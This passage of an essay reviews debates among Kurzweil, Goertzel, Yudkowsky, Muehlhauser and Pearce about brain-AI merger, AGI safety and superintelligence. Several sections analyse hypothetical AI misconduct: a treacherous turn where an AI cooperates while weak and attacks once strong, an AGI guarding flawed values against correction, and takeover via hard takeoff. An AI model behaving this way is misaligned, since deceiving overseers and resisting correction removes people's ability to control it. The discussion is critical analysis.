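His dates could be too early or too late, so it helps to look at how far the two technologies have come. The most prominent brain implant company is Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Musk thinks its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, may foreshadow a future in which humans and machines become one. Arbaugh received his implant in January 2024. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of the company's announcements, counts three patients by the end of 2024 and 21 by January 2026. In November 2026 the company said it had worked with more than thirty, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026).

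The implant records the activity of neurons that control the hands and arms, and software turns it into commands. Patients who can't move their limbs use it to control a cursor or a phone, and one has fed himself with a robotic arm. Arbaugh has gone back to university to study neuroscience. Several patients have reached about 8 to 10 bits of information per second, the same range as an able-bodied person using a mouse. Others type up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

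Academic researchers report similar results. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a participant who typed 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* compares this with the 90 characters a minute that a system reached several years earlier, an improvement of about a fifth. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims more than 200 bits per second for a rival implant, but this is the company's own benchmark, and it measures how much information the device collects, not how much a patient can communicate.

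These devices are wonderful for people with paralysis, but they have hardly begun to bring about a merger. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink's next target for patients who have lost their voices is 140 words a minute, roughly the speed of conversation. If the company reaches that target, a paralysed person will be able to communicate with an AI about as fast as anyone who can talk to a phone. All of these systems carry intentions out of the brain, but Kurzweil's merger also needs signals to go into it, with enough detail for digital neurons to take part in a thought.

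Subsense hopes to read and stimulate neurons using particles that people inhale through the nose and a cap fitted with magnetic coils. It is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed in September was a non-working mock-up. Its chief executive said some of Kurzweil's ideas "still belong to the future", as quoted in International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

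Meanwhile, hundreds of millions of people use AI systems that write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silicon Valley's leaders think AI now drives change faster than humans can keep up. They may be exaggerating because they have products to sell, but nobody makes a comparable claim about brain implants, not even the people who sell them.

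Kurzweil would warn against judging an exponential process by its early stages. He points out that after seven years the Human Genome Project had collected only one per cent of the genome, and critics expected it to take seven centuries. One per cent is about seven doublings from a hundred, and by his account the project finished seven years later. Neuralink's patient numbers have grown about tenfold in two years, but even a thousand times as many patients moving cursors would not mean that people had merged with AI. The law of accelerating returns is about the price of information, and it doesn't make brain tissue heal faster or shorten the years doctors need to find out whether a device is safe. Neuralink has only now received permission for its first pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can lead to approval. TechRadar's *Neuralink just got FDA approval to a launch a trial* explains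 that this doesn't mean doctors can prescribe the implant or that it works as the company claims.

### Who would be in charge of a merged mind?

Even if the merger comes in time, people who expand their intelligence a millionfold by adding digital neurons will do about a millionth of their thinking with the original brain. It is not obvious why the original brain would stay in charge.

Kurzweil's story about the neocortex suggests a good reply. The neocortex is much larger than the older parts of the brain beneath it, yet it spends much of its effort satisfying their drives for things like food, sex and safety. A small part that sets the goals can direct a large part that works out how to reach them. Perhaps our brains would likewise set the goals for the digital neurons, and the whole system would serve ordinary human desires.

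But evolution had a long time to make that arrangement work. An ancestor whose new neocortex ignored hunger would have starved and left no descendants. Even so, the neocortex can still override hunger, as it does when someone goes on hunger strike. Digital neurons would come from a company that had trained them for its own purposes and could change them overnight. If the system they belonged to had goals of its own, it might end up controlling the biological brain.

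In the January 2026 interview, Kurzweil said that people who have merged won't know which of their ideas come from the brain and which from the computer. He meant this to show how complete the merger will be. Not knowing is harmless if the brain and the computer have the same goals, but alarming if they don't. People can distrust an adviser, ask for a second opinion or put down the phone, but they have no such defence against a suggestion that feels exactly like their own thought.

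His deeper reply is that it wouldn't matter if the machine part took over. He expects us to become "more and more non-biological", and he defines a human as "the species that changes itself". On this view, a mind that is almost entirely machine is as human as we are, so the machine part can't usurp anything. This brings him much closer to Moravec than he usually sounds. But if the machine part has different values from ours, then machines have gradually replaced humanity from the inside, even if we call the result human. The merger was supposed to guarantee that our values would survive, but it does so only if the machine part already shares them.

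In a passage that Fortune quotes, the philosopher Susan Schneider objects that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it. Kurzweil, like Moravec, thinks that a person is a pattern and can survive gradual change, as a child survives growing up. But this view is less reassuring about merging with AI than about being copied exactly, because the merger is meant to change the pattern enormously. Pearce separately worries that the digital part would not be conscious.

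Torres asks who will own the computers that digital minds run on, and is certain that billionaires would never let everyone else join them. Kurzweil said in 2017 that only the rich can afford a new technology while it works badly, and that by the time it works well it is almost free. Smartphones are evidence for this, and Torres gives no comparable evidence that the rich would keep the merger to themselves. But cheap access doesn't give people ownership. A company can still alter or shut down a free service, and with Kurzweil's brain link that service would be part of the customer's mind.

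## From 2000: Ben Goertzel argues that AGI can be raised well

Kurzweil mostly answered the pessimists from a distance, but Goertzel argued with Yudkowsky in person for years. *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, which Goertzel published in October 2025, describes how their argument began. In 2000 his company Webmind was openly trying to build an AGI in New York alongside its commercial products. Yudkowsky came to try to persuade the staff to stop, or at least to think much harder about how to make an AGI good for everyone. He also showed Goertzel Flare, a programming language he was designing so he could build an AGI himself.

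Goertzel calls this a contradiction. He says Yudkowsky has alternated ever since between believing that only he can build a safe AGI and believing that anyone who builds one will kill everyone. This is a little unfair, because in 2000 Yudkowsky was only beginning to work on precautions and could consistently ask a rival to take them while continuing his own work. He reached the second view later, and then stopped trying to build AGI. In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) remembers the Yudkowsky of around 2000 as more excited than frightened.

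The warning Goertzel heard in 2000 was therefore mild, but he had plenty of chances to hear the severe one. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for *Artificial General Intelligence*, the 2005 book that Goertzel edited and that popularised the term. In 2008 the Singularity Institute helped fund the start of OpenCog, and Goertzel became the institute's Director of Research. (In 2025 he dated this to the early 2000s, but his 2010 account is much closer to the events.) When the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, he gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. By 2010 he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject.

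So Goertzel knew the case for alarm when he rejected it. In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he said he would give up his life's work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. This is some evidence against the suspicion that he rejected the case to avoid giving up that work.

### The Scary Idea

In autumn 2010 Goertzel blogged about his latest AGI project, and readers influenced by the Singularity Institute filled the comments with hopes that the project would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure it was safe amounted to committing the Holocaust. He answered on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished. The "Scary Idea" is that building an advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very likely cause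 the involuntary end of the human race.

Goertzel complained that nobody had set out the argument for this in one place, so he assembled it himself from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift into having little or no respect for ours.
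3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI has a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably produce something that doesn't respect our right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows if the claims are true. He found the claim about random minds plausible but wasn't convinced of it, and he doubted the others more.

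He also thought the argument about random minds was irrelevant. Earlier in 2010 he and his father taught a class on the singularity at Rutgers University, and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave a guest lecture. By his account, she said that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and that people like him wanted to build one with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it in a caring way and bring it into society. She then argued instead that any risk of extinction calls for great care. He says he had much the same conversation with five other people connected with the institute, including Yudkowsky.

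Goertzel is right that a random draw is a bad model of engineering. A random string of letters almost never forms a sentence, but we can't infer from this that an author is unlikely to write one. The random-draw argument does show that an AI won't be friendly unless something steers it towards friendliness, and the result then depends on how accurate the steering is. Deliberate design can still miss its aim, just as someone writing in a language she barely knows may say something she didn't mean.

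Goertzel disputed the claim that human values are fragile, arguing that they have changed a great deal over history, already take many forms, and will keep changing alongside AGI. But all that variety occurred in creatures with human brains, so values that are robust when passed from one person to another could still be fragile when passed to a machine with a very different design.

Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff was possible but said he couldn't estimate the odds. He thought one was very unlikely before an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress up to that level to be fairly gradual, which would give people time to study early AGIs. He also had no strong sense of how likely a hard takeoff was to go badly if the AGI seemed friendly but nobody had proved that it was. He suspected this would depend on features of the AGI that researchers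 would discover through experiments.

These answers undermine the words "highly likely", but they leave a lot of room for alarm. For illustration, someone with no strong sense of the odds might give a hard takeoff a 50 per cent chance of happening, and a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster if it does. The chance of disaster by this route would then be 25 per cent, which is far from certain but more risk than most people would accept to board a plane.

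Goertzel replies that not building AGI is dangerous too. People die every day of diseases that an AGI might cure, and he thought humans might be unable to manage the other technologies they were creating without help. In his 2015 review he judged the odds of advanced AI killing everyone to be "not that high" and the odds of it saving us from terrorists with other advanced weapons to be "pretty high". He gave no figures and admitted that arguing about such estimates is tricky. Much of the dispute depends on these two guesses. Someone who shares his fear of engineered viruses and his confidence that AGI would help against them could reasonably accept a risk from AGI that would otherwise be intolerable.

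Goertzel did worry about nasty people using early AGIs for mass destruction, much more than he worried about hard takeoffs. He also worried that such people might hastily build a superhuman AGI that then did bad things "of its own volition", but he insisted that this was different from the Scary Idea. The difference is smaller than he suggests, because a well-meaning builder can be hasty too, especially in a race.

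Goertzel supported his view by pointing out that most other knowledgeable futurists, including Hanson, Kurzweil and Bostrom, rejected the Scary Idea. Five years later, he could no longer count Bostrom among them. In the 2015 review, he described Bostrom's book as a more rigorous and sober presentation of the same idea, though he didn't find the arguments any stronger.

### Can anyone prove that an AGI is safe?

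Goertzel doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible. A proof about a program applies to a real machine only if certain assumptions about the physical world are true, and physicists sometimes revise their theories. Nobody knows how to turn everyday ideas of safety or friendliness into a goal precise enough for a proof. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals however much it rewrote itself, but it would need too much computing power to be practical.

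In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) accepted that no method was likely to guarantee a friendly AGI, but denied that the only options were to hold back research or proceed recklessly. Goertzel has since become more hostile to efforts to prove AGI safe. In May 2024 he published a newsletter post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

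Goertzel wants to develop artificial toddlers and robot maids in a way similar to how engineers build bridges. Engineers have no proof that a bridge will never fall, so they add wide safety margins, test their materials and learn from the bridges that do collapse. This method works very well as long as someone survives each failure and can learn from it. If an early AGI could kill everyone, the lack of a proof would be a reason to wait, even for a very long time.

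### Stupid goals

Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Singularity Institute by 2012, conceded one of Goertzel's complaints. He said the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. The two men also argued at length about whether a superintelligence could have a ridiculous goal, such as rearranging every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse.

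Goertzel thought this was probably impossible. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so he expected any real mind to rely partly on processes that its goals don't govern. Those processes interact with the world and can gradually change the mind's goals. He thought a highly intelligent system that could revise its top-level goals in light of experience would be very unlikely to end up wanting a universe of Mickey Mouses. He called the goal "stupid" and out of harmony with the cosmos, but admitted that he couldn't say rigorously what that meant. Muehlhauser answered that the goal was stupid only by human standards, and that the machine would have no reason to apply them.

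*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) turned to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Goertzel allowed that the thesis might be true in principle, but asked why anyone should care. He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis", that in the real world a mind's level of intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. In his 2015 review he made the same point with a joke. He said that thermodynamics in principle allows your head to rearrange itself into a three-headed robot chicken that loves Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about it.

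The joke is a good reply to anyone who goes straight from "possible" to "probable". But physicists can explain why the chicken is extremely improbable, and Goertzel had no comparable explanation of why stupid goals would be. He argued, for example, that a superintelligence would be unlikely to devote itself to calculating the digits of pi, because the task is too simple to need one. However, even a simple goal can take up any amount of intelligence. As a reader pointed out, people already spend happy careers looking for patterns in pi's digits, inventing faster algorithms and building special computers to run them.

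Even if Goertzel is right that an AI's goals drift, he hasn't shown that they drift towards kindness. The only direction he offers is harmony with the cosmos. The processes that wear away an AI's obsession with Mickey Mouse could also wear away its concern for human beings.

At the end of the dialogue, Goertzel said he had a strong intuition that OpenCog, if people raised it properly, would turn out benevolent and help bring about a good singularity. He acknowledged that he could rationally argue only that it might. He wrote that in his case, as in Muehlhauser's, "reason is far weaker than intuition".

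He added that in a democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, whereas stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is mostly accurate as a description, but it is a poor rule for projects that could kill people who never agreed to them. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that the drug is reasonably safe, and its critics don't have to prove first that it is deadly.

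### A nanny for humanity

Goertzel made his most surprising proposal between the blog post and the dialogue. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) suggested building a machine to keep the world under control while people worked out how to have a good singularity. The machine would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of an enormous number of robots. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI after at most 200 years.

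Its goals would include strong inhibitions against rewriting those goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to listen to thoughtful people who said it was misinterpreting its instructions.

Goertzel said that much of his personality rebelled against the idea of an AI nanny, since he hates bosses and bureaucracies. But he thought nobody could stop technology from advancing, that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with it, and that human institutions were too slow to keep up. He reached the conclusion "gradually and reluctantly". *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, his 2012 journal article developing the proposal, even considers a nanny that would prevent the singularity forever.

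Although Goertzel was the optimist in this debate, he suggested that a machine, an "AI nanny", should police the whole planet for two centuries. He shared much of Yudkowsky's anxiety about where technology was heading, and agreed that it is very hard to keep an AI's goals stable while it radically rewrites itself. He meant the nanny to avoid that problem by not rewriting itself much.

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that programming a safe nanny would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel answered in the dialogue that a nanny should be much easier to build because it wouldn't need a design suited to radical self-modification. But that removes only one of the problems, because somebody would still have to tell the machine what counts as a threat or a disease, and what a majority would oppose if it knew. These are the fuzzy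 human concepts that Goertzel said nobody could make precise. He admitted that this was a tough problem with no perfect solution, and said the real question was whether the alternatives were better.

Critics also asked why the nanny wouldn't change its goals and become a dictator. Goertzel told them not to anthropomorphise. He argued that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic inclination to change them. That is a good answer, but it is very close to what Muehlhauser told him about Mickey Mouse. Goertzel could reply that the nanny's designers forbid it to change its goals, while the other machine is free to do so. But if every real mind runs partly on processes outside its explicit goals, as he said in 2012, those processes should affect the nanny too.

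### Growing up

In the 2015 review, Goertzel argued that the whole debate starts from the wrong picture of a mind. In his first book, in 1993, he had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He still found this definition useful for engineering, but had come to think it missed something important. He preferred the idea of "open-ended intelligence", from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They describe a process in which many different parts interact, settle into new patterns of cooperation and form larger wholes, without a goal fixed beforehand. Their examples include the evolution of life, the growth of a brain, beehives and human societies.

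On this view, a mind outgrows its early goals as it develops. Goertzel's main example is a child. A four-year-old may want sweets more than anything else, but as she grows up she starts to care about friends, then perhaps about music or medicine. Most of these interests would have meant nothing to her at four. If she were a pure optimiser, she would instead become an adult who was very good at getting sweets. Goertzel thinks that a mind which only gets better at pursuing its original goals hasn't really developed.

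Goertzel therefore puts his trust in the conditions in which an AGI grows up. He expected OpenCog to begin as a childlike "idiot savant" and learn about the world from human teachers. In his 2025 reply, he said that people can control an AGI's cognitive architecture, who owns it, and what work it does while it is learning. He argues that an AGI that spends its early years in education, healthcare and science should pick up better habits than one that spends them maximising a company's profits or helping an army win. His current system, Hyperon, is meant to be able to reflect on itself and act as a moral agent. He thinks this makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

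Goertzel used this picture to answer a standard worry about badly specified goals. Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that is told to make us smile and paralyses our faces into permanent grins. Goertzel replied that only a machine maximising a short written formula would do this. He argued that a system that had absorbed human values from years of contact with people would know what a smile is for. He conceded that such a system might still learn the wrong lessons, and it might also understand human values without caring about them.

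Raising a child well also depends on capacities her parents don't have to install, such as those for affection, shame and sympathy. Goertzel would have to build the equivalent of these into his AGI before anyone could raise it well. He wants a roughly human-like design, but he told Muehlhauser that it should be much more inclined than people are to choose its actions rationally from its goals. People, however, are often decent because they feel bad about doing what would best serve their goals.

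An open-ended process can have good or bad results. Evolution, one of Goertzel's favourite examples, produced loving parents as well as wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive, and he calls it extremely cruel and wasteful.

### The reply to "everyone dies"

In his 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel agreed that nobody can be certain that AGI won't cause human extinction, but called the leap from there to "everybody dies" a failure of imagination. He thinks a superintelligence could understand the universe deeply while pursuing a narrow, psychopathic goal, but sees no rational reason to expect it. He repeated that the AGIs people build will be our "mind children" rather than random minds, and will start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

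He also claimed that language models have shown that intelligence and values aren't orthogonal. As evidence, he said that training can meaningfully influence their behavior, and that more intelligent animals tend to be more compassionate. The point about training seems to support orthogonality instead. If developers can train the same model to be helpful or vicious, then its values depend on its training, not its intelligence. The influence of training is much better evidence for his more modest claim that machines can learn values from us.

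Goertzel accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader corrected him in a comment on the post, pointing out that the book's claim is about AIs built with anything like current techniques. Goertzel is skeptical of those techniques too. He believes that language models lack the architecture for human-level AGI, and says his own team designed Hyperon very differently, partly to make it more capable of deliberately acting well. He could therefore accept much of what the book says about today's companies and still hope that his own approach would turn out better, though he would then have to worry that the companies might build AGI first.

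### Would a good start last?

A human-like starting point helps us only if the AGI's values survive as it rewrites itself. In the 2015 review, Goertzel listed six claims that he attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and he tended to agree with the first four. One of these was that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals will probably stop pursuing them if it can modify itself freely. He partly agreed with the fifth, that such an AGI will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values.

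That is an enormous concession from someone who relies on where an AGI starts. A simple illustration shows the problem. Suppose an AGI revises itself 100 times, and each revision independently has a 99 per cent chance of preserving its good values. The chance that they survive all 100 revisions is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37 per cent. After 1,000 revisions it is less than one in 20,000. The numbers are invented, but they show that a process can be very reliable at every step and still fail in the end.

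Goertzel would object to the word "independently", because he expects an AGI to develop continuously, in contact with people who can notice when something goes wrong and help correct it. If they repaired nine out of every ten losses, the chance of a lasting loss would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per revision. The values would then have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 revisions, compared with about 37 per cent without repairs.

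But if the AGI goes on to revise itself 1,000 times, the chance falls back to about 37 per cent, even with the same help. Helping would also get harder as the AGI became more intelligent, because people would have to recognise mistakes in a mind they no longer understood. Goertzel expects the gap between human-level AGI and the singularity to be much shorter than the 16 years Kurzweil allows, so most of the upbringing would have to happen before the AGI reached our level.

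Bostrom's worry about a "treacherous turn" makes those early years harder to rely on. In his example, an AI cooperates because it is weak, then attacks once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel replied that this is possible but not especially likely, and that researchers could find out when it happens by experimenting on AIs less intelligent than humans. Such experiments would catch AIs that turned on people too early or hid their intentions clumsily, but they would be less likely to catch one that waited until it could win.

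Muehlhauser, by contrast, thought that a self-modifying agent would protect its final goals, as the imaginary paperclip maker does when it refuses to rewrite itself. If so, the 99 per cent in the illustration is much too low, because the AGI would reject any revision that threatened its values. That would be welcome if its values were good, but it would protect slightly wrong values just as carefully and resist the people trying to correct it. Goertzel therefore can't solve his problem by borrowing this argument, because the AGI's builders would then have to get its values right before it could defend them, and Yudkowsky thinks they will fail to do that.

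Goertzel doesn't accept that advanced minds will guard their goals. He imagines two AGIs struggling for power. One will build any successor that is powerful enough, while the other will only build successors that share its identity and goals. The first has more designs to choose from, so it will probably win. This is a clever objection to Bostrom, but it is bad for humans, because an AGI that only builds successors that care about us has also restricted its choice of designs and should lose for the same reason. Moravec's machines in space faced the same problem.

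Goertzel's best answer is an AGI that changes most of its goals as it grows up but keeps caring about people. Many humans do something similar when they change their careers, politics and religion but still love their children. An AGI that cared about people might check each change to its goals to make sure it would still care about them afterwards. But then part of its mind would have to stay fixed while the rest developed, and its designers would have to work out how to make that part good and keep it stable. This was the aim of Friendly AI from the beginning. Goertzel and Yudkowsky would then disagree mostly about whether people can achieve it through careful upbringing and experiment or need a theory first.

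Goertzel also argues that an AGI with alien values might not harm us. He rejected only the sixth claim on his list, that such an AGI would quite likely bring about the end of the human race. He suggested that very advanced AGIs might go off to some place we can't detect, and noted that humans haven't made ants obsolete. People do often pour concrete over ants, though, without any wish to exterminate them. Goertzel himself said we can't know what would happen, any more than ants can predict whether people moving to a new continent will destroy their colonies.

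In 2010, readers of the website LessWrong discussed a more hopeful possibility while arguing about Goertzel's blog post. One suggested that a superintelligence would gain from trading with humans even if it were better than us at everything, because it couldn't do everything at once. Vladimir Nesov replied that this only shows that trading with us is better than ignoring us. If ignoring us is worth 0 to the machine, trading with us is worth 1, and using our atoms to build something more productive is worth 5, it will use our atoms unless it cares about us or we can stop it.

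### Many owners

Goertzel wants as many people as possible to have a say in AGI. He founded OpenCog as an open-source project, so anyone could read and change its code, and he now promotes decentralised AI through SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance. In 2015 he attacked what he called "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that only a small, brilliant elite can be trusted with AGI. Bostrom had written that the scientists on an international project might have to live isolated from the rest of the world. Goertzel quoted Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer on technology, who called this "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few.

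That question is serious for anybody who hopes to make AGI obedient, because an obedient AGI is only as good as the people it obeys. Goertzel also argues that decentralisation is technically safer. If thousands or millions of people help develop and govern an AGI, it is less likely to end up with one faction's narrow goals. He compares this with open-source software, which is often safer than secret code because more people can look for mistakes.

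But many people can share control of one system, which adds no extra chances of disaster, or each build their own. Open-source code makes it easy to build many, since anyone can copy it and develop it in private. Goertzel admits that a dictator or a terrorist group could do this, though he expects them to move more slowly than the worldwide community of developers.

Another invented example shows what is at stake. If one project has a 1 per cent chance of producing an AGI that tries to destroy humanity, 100 independent projects with the same risk have a chance of

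1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

of producing at least one. If a single such AGI is enough to kill everyone, decentralisation has turned a small risk into a probable disaster.

Goertzel could answer that the other AGIs would fight back. If they stop nine dangerous AGIs out of ten, the risk of catastrophe from 100 projects falls to about 10 per cent. Whether that is better than having a single project depends on who runs it. A project run by a secretive elite with bad judgement might easily be ten times as dangerous as the average open project, which would make the two approaches about equally risky. So decentralisation makes sense if defence is much easier than attack, or if the likely alternative is a reckless monopoly. His comparison with software doesn't settle either point. Most users of an open-source browser install the correction when volunteers find a flaw, but someone who has copied an AGI to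 build weapons won't install a correction that prevents this.

Decentralisation also creates a problem for another part of Goertzel's case. Bostrom's claim that almost any AI would seek resources goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the claim might hold for a population of separate AIs competing for resources, but that he didn't expect such a population to exist. Yet three years later he wrote that open-source development makes it more likely that several AGIs will emerge in different places for different purposes. He thought they would have to coordinate, and might even fuse into a "mindplex", a network of minds that are less separate than ours. If they compete instead, he will have helped create the conditions under which he said Omohundro's claim might hold.

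He also argues that the alternatives are worse. In 2025 he warned that fear of AGI would either drive research underground, to the least scrupulous people, or lead to regulations that put a small elite in charge. He also thought the doom story distracted people from the dangerous years between early AGI and superintelligence, when mass unemployment in countries that can't afford a basic income could lead to terrorism and fascist crackdowns. An AGI raised in those conditions might turn out badly. This is a good reason to care about what happens to people during the transition, but it is also a reason for him to want a slower transition.

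### Still unconvinced in 2026

Goertzel still wants to build AGI quickly. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Doom Debates, Shapira questioned him about most of these issues. Goertzel expected AGI by 2029, and the chapter on what happens next is titled "FOOM in a Matter of Months" ("foom" is slang for a hard takeoff). If he now expects the takeoff to last only months, his forecast leaves people very little time to guide an AGI once it has overtaken them.

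Goertzel told Shapira that the orthogonality thesis was "a very dishonest and misleading idea". When Shapira suggested that an AI pursuing its own goals could prevent us from achieving ours, Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe. But this has happened between humans, when people have lost their land to a more powerful neighbour.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed him. Two days later Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, called the proposal "dubious" and repeated that Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis was "extremely incorrect".

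Goertzel told Shapira that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it started out "kind of nasty". He said he had tried to convince himself that this was true but had not "quite managed to yet".

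## From 2012: David Pearce expects superintelligence to be biological and compassionate

Pearce has the kind of argument that Goertzel was looking for. He thinks that a superintelligence would be compassionate, provided that it can feel.

Pearce came to AI from ethics, through the campaign to abolish suffering that he launched with *The Hedonistic Imperative* in 1995. He wants to move the whole scale of feeling upwards but keep the difference between better and worse, because a creature that feels equally wonderful whatever happens has no reason to take its hand off a hot stove. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), a collection of his posts, he supposes that human feelings now range from −10 to +10 and imagines descendants whose feelings range from +70 to +100. He originally expected this change to take hundreds of years.

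### Humans who rewrite themselves

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) described an intelligence explosion in which people improve their own minds. Adults would edit the genes in their brains with the help of narrow AI, meaning programs that are good at one kind of task. The software would predict the effects of an edit, the edit would make the person cleverer, and cleverer people would write better software. They might also grow extra neurons and reshape their skulls to make room for them. Pearce thinks that improving only the genes people pass to their children would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, so the speed of his explosion depends on adults experimenting on themselves. Humanity's successors would be its own descendants, and they would still have living brains.

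In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) supports this with what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. But if that is true of people, it should also be true of software, which is much easier to change. Programmers can copy a promising AI, which they can't do with a person, and test a modification within days. The effects of a gene on brain development may take twenty years to appear.

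Pearce expects computer simulations to shorten the wait. In a reply printed after Pearce's chapter, the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh objected that a simulation would miss side effects unless it was completely faithful to the real world. Toyota's engineers missed a rare fault in the brakes of the Prius, which is far simpler than a human being. Nourbakhsh also recalled that roboticists in the 1980s tried to build intelligence in layers and found that the second layer caused errors in the first, and that by the fourth layer the side effects had overwhelmed the project.

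One of Pearce's own examples supports this objection. Mice with extra copies of the gene for the NR2B receptor learn better, but they also seem to be more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person with this change could add a version of another gene, SCN9A, that dulls pain. That might work, but he admits that the complications soon multiply. Progress in humans has also been slow. In June 2026, a *Nature* report on the first precise genome editing of human embryos described the technique as far from ready for the clinic (linked in Pearce, 2026).

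Pearce considers several ways to make people kinder, since greater intelligence would not automatically do so. The drug MDMA, or ecstasy, makes people affectionate, but its effects are brief and it may damage neurons. Raising people's levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in trust, could leave them open to exploitation by anyone who had not done the same, and might make them more hostile to outsiders. His long-term solution is to engineer people to feel what others feel. He concedes that humans will kill and abuse billions of humans and other animals before this could happen. There is also a danger that, in the meantime, some people might have greatly enhanced intelligence but only ordinary human sympathies.

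### Fusion and replacement

Pearce calls his scenario co-evolution and contrasts it with two others. In fusion, which he associates with Kurzweil, people join their brains to AI and eventually upload themselves. In replacement, which he associates with Good and Yudkowsky, self-improving software surpasses humans and may well destroy them. Pearce also mentions the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who predicts that humans will fight and lose a war against superintelligent machines, with billions of deaths.

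Pearce accepts part of the fusion story. He expects people to have brain chips that let them do whatever their machines can do, but he thinks the living brain will remain central. He rejects uploading. Someone with a written record of one of Garry Kasparov's chess games can replay every move without knowing how the pieces felt, or even whether there were any, since Kasparov may have played online. Similarly, a computer might reproduce a person's behaviour but not their experience. This is a fair warning against judging an upload by its behaviour. But an upload would also copy the brain's organisation, and Moravec's neuron-replacement argument gives a reason to think that experience may depend only on that organisation.

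Pearce rejects replacement mainly because he thinks software can't be a mind with purposes of its own. He also tells a parable about how hard a rebellion would be. In it, we are programs in someone else's simulation and become superintelligent overnight. To defeat the simulators, we would have to work out what their world is like, understand their minds better than they do, and get them to build copies of us there. Pearce thinks software would face similar obstacles if it tried to defeat us. But the simulated people know nothing about the outside world, whereas companies train AI on billions of descriptions of our world and let it send messages and run programs there.

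Pearce considers human beings a greater threat than rogue software, and points out that men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. Those killings are a good reason to fear men, but they are little evidence about superintelligent software, which did not exist then. The two dangers can also combine, as Pearce recognises when he warns about weapons that use AI.

### From feeling pain to helping everyone

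Pearce puts his hope in what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence, a mind that masters conscious experience as well as formal problem-solving. Besides the abilities that IQ tests measure, it would have a unified self, understand other minds, know what matters and be able to explore unfamiliar kinds of experience. Pearce thinks that faster processors clearly improve only the IQ-test abilities. He calls a mind with only those abilities "autistic", which is unfair to autistic people, who have feelings and often care a great deal about others.

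His argument that a full-spectrum superintelligence would be benevolent has four steps:

1. Anyone in agony knows that agony is bad, because they feel it.
2. A full-spectrum superintelligence would grasp every subject's experience as it grasps its own.
3. Such knowledge moves whoever has it, as the pain of a burn makes you pull your hand out of a fire.
4. A full-spectrum superintelligence would therefore act impartially for the good of all sentient beings.

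This is a version of motivational internalism, but it relies on feeling rather than on reasoning, as the young Yudkowsky's version did. That is an advantage, because Yudkowsky had to explain how a machine could get from facts to values, while a person with a hand in a fire can move it without settling that question first.

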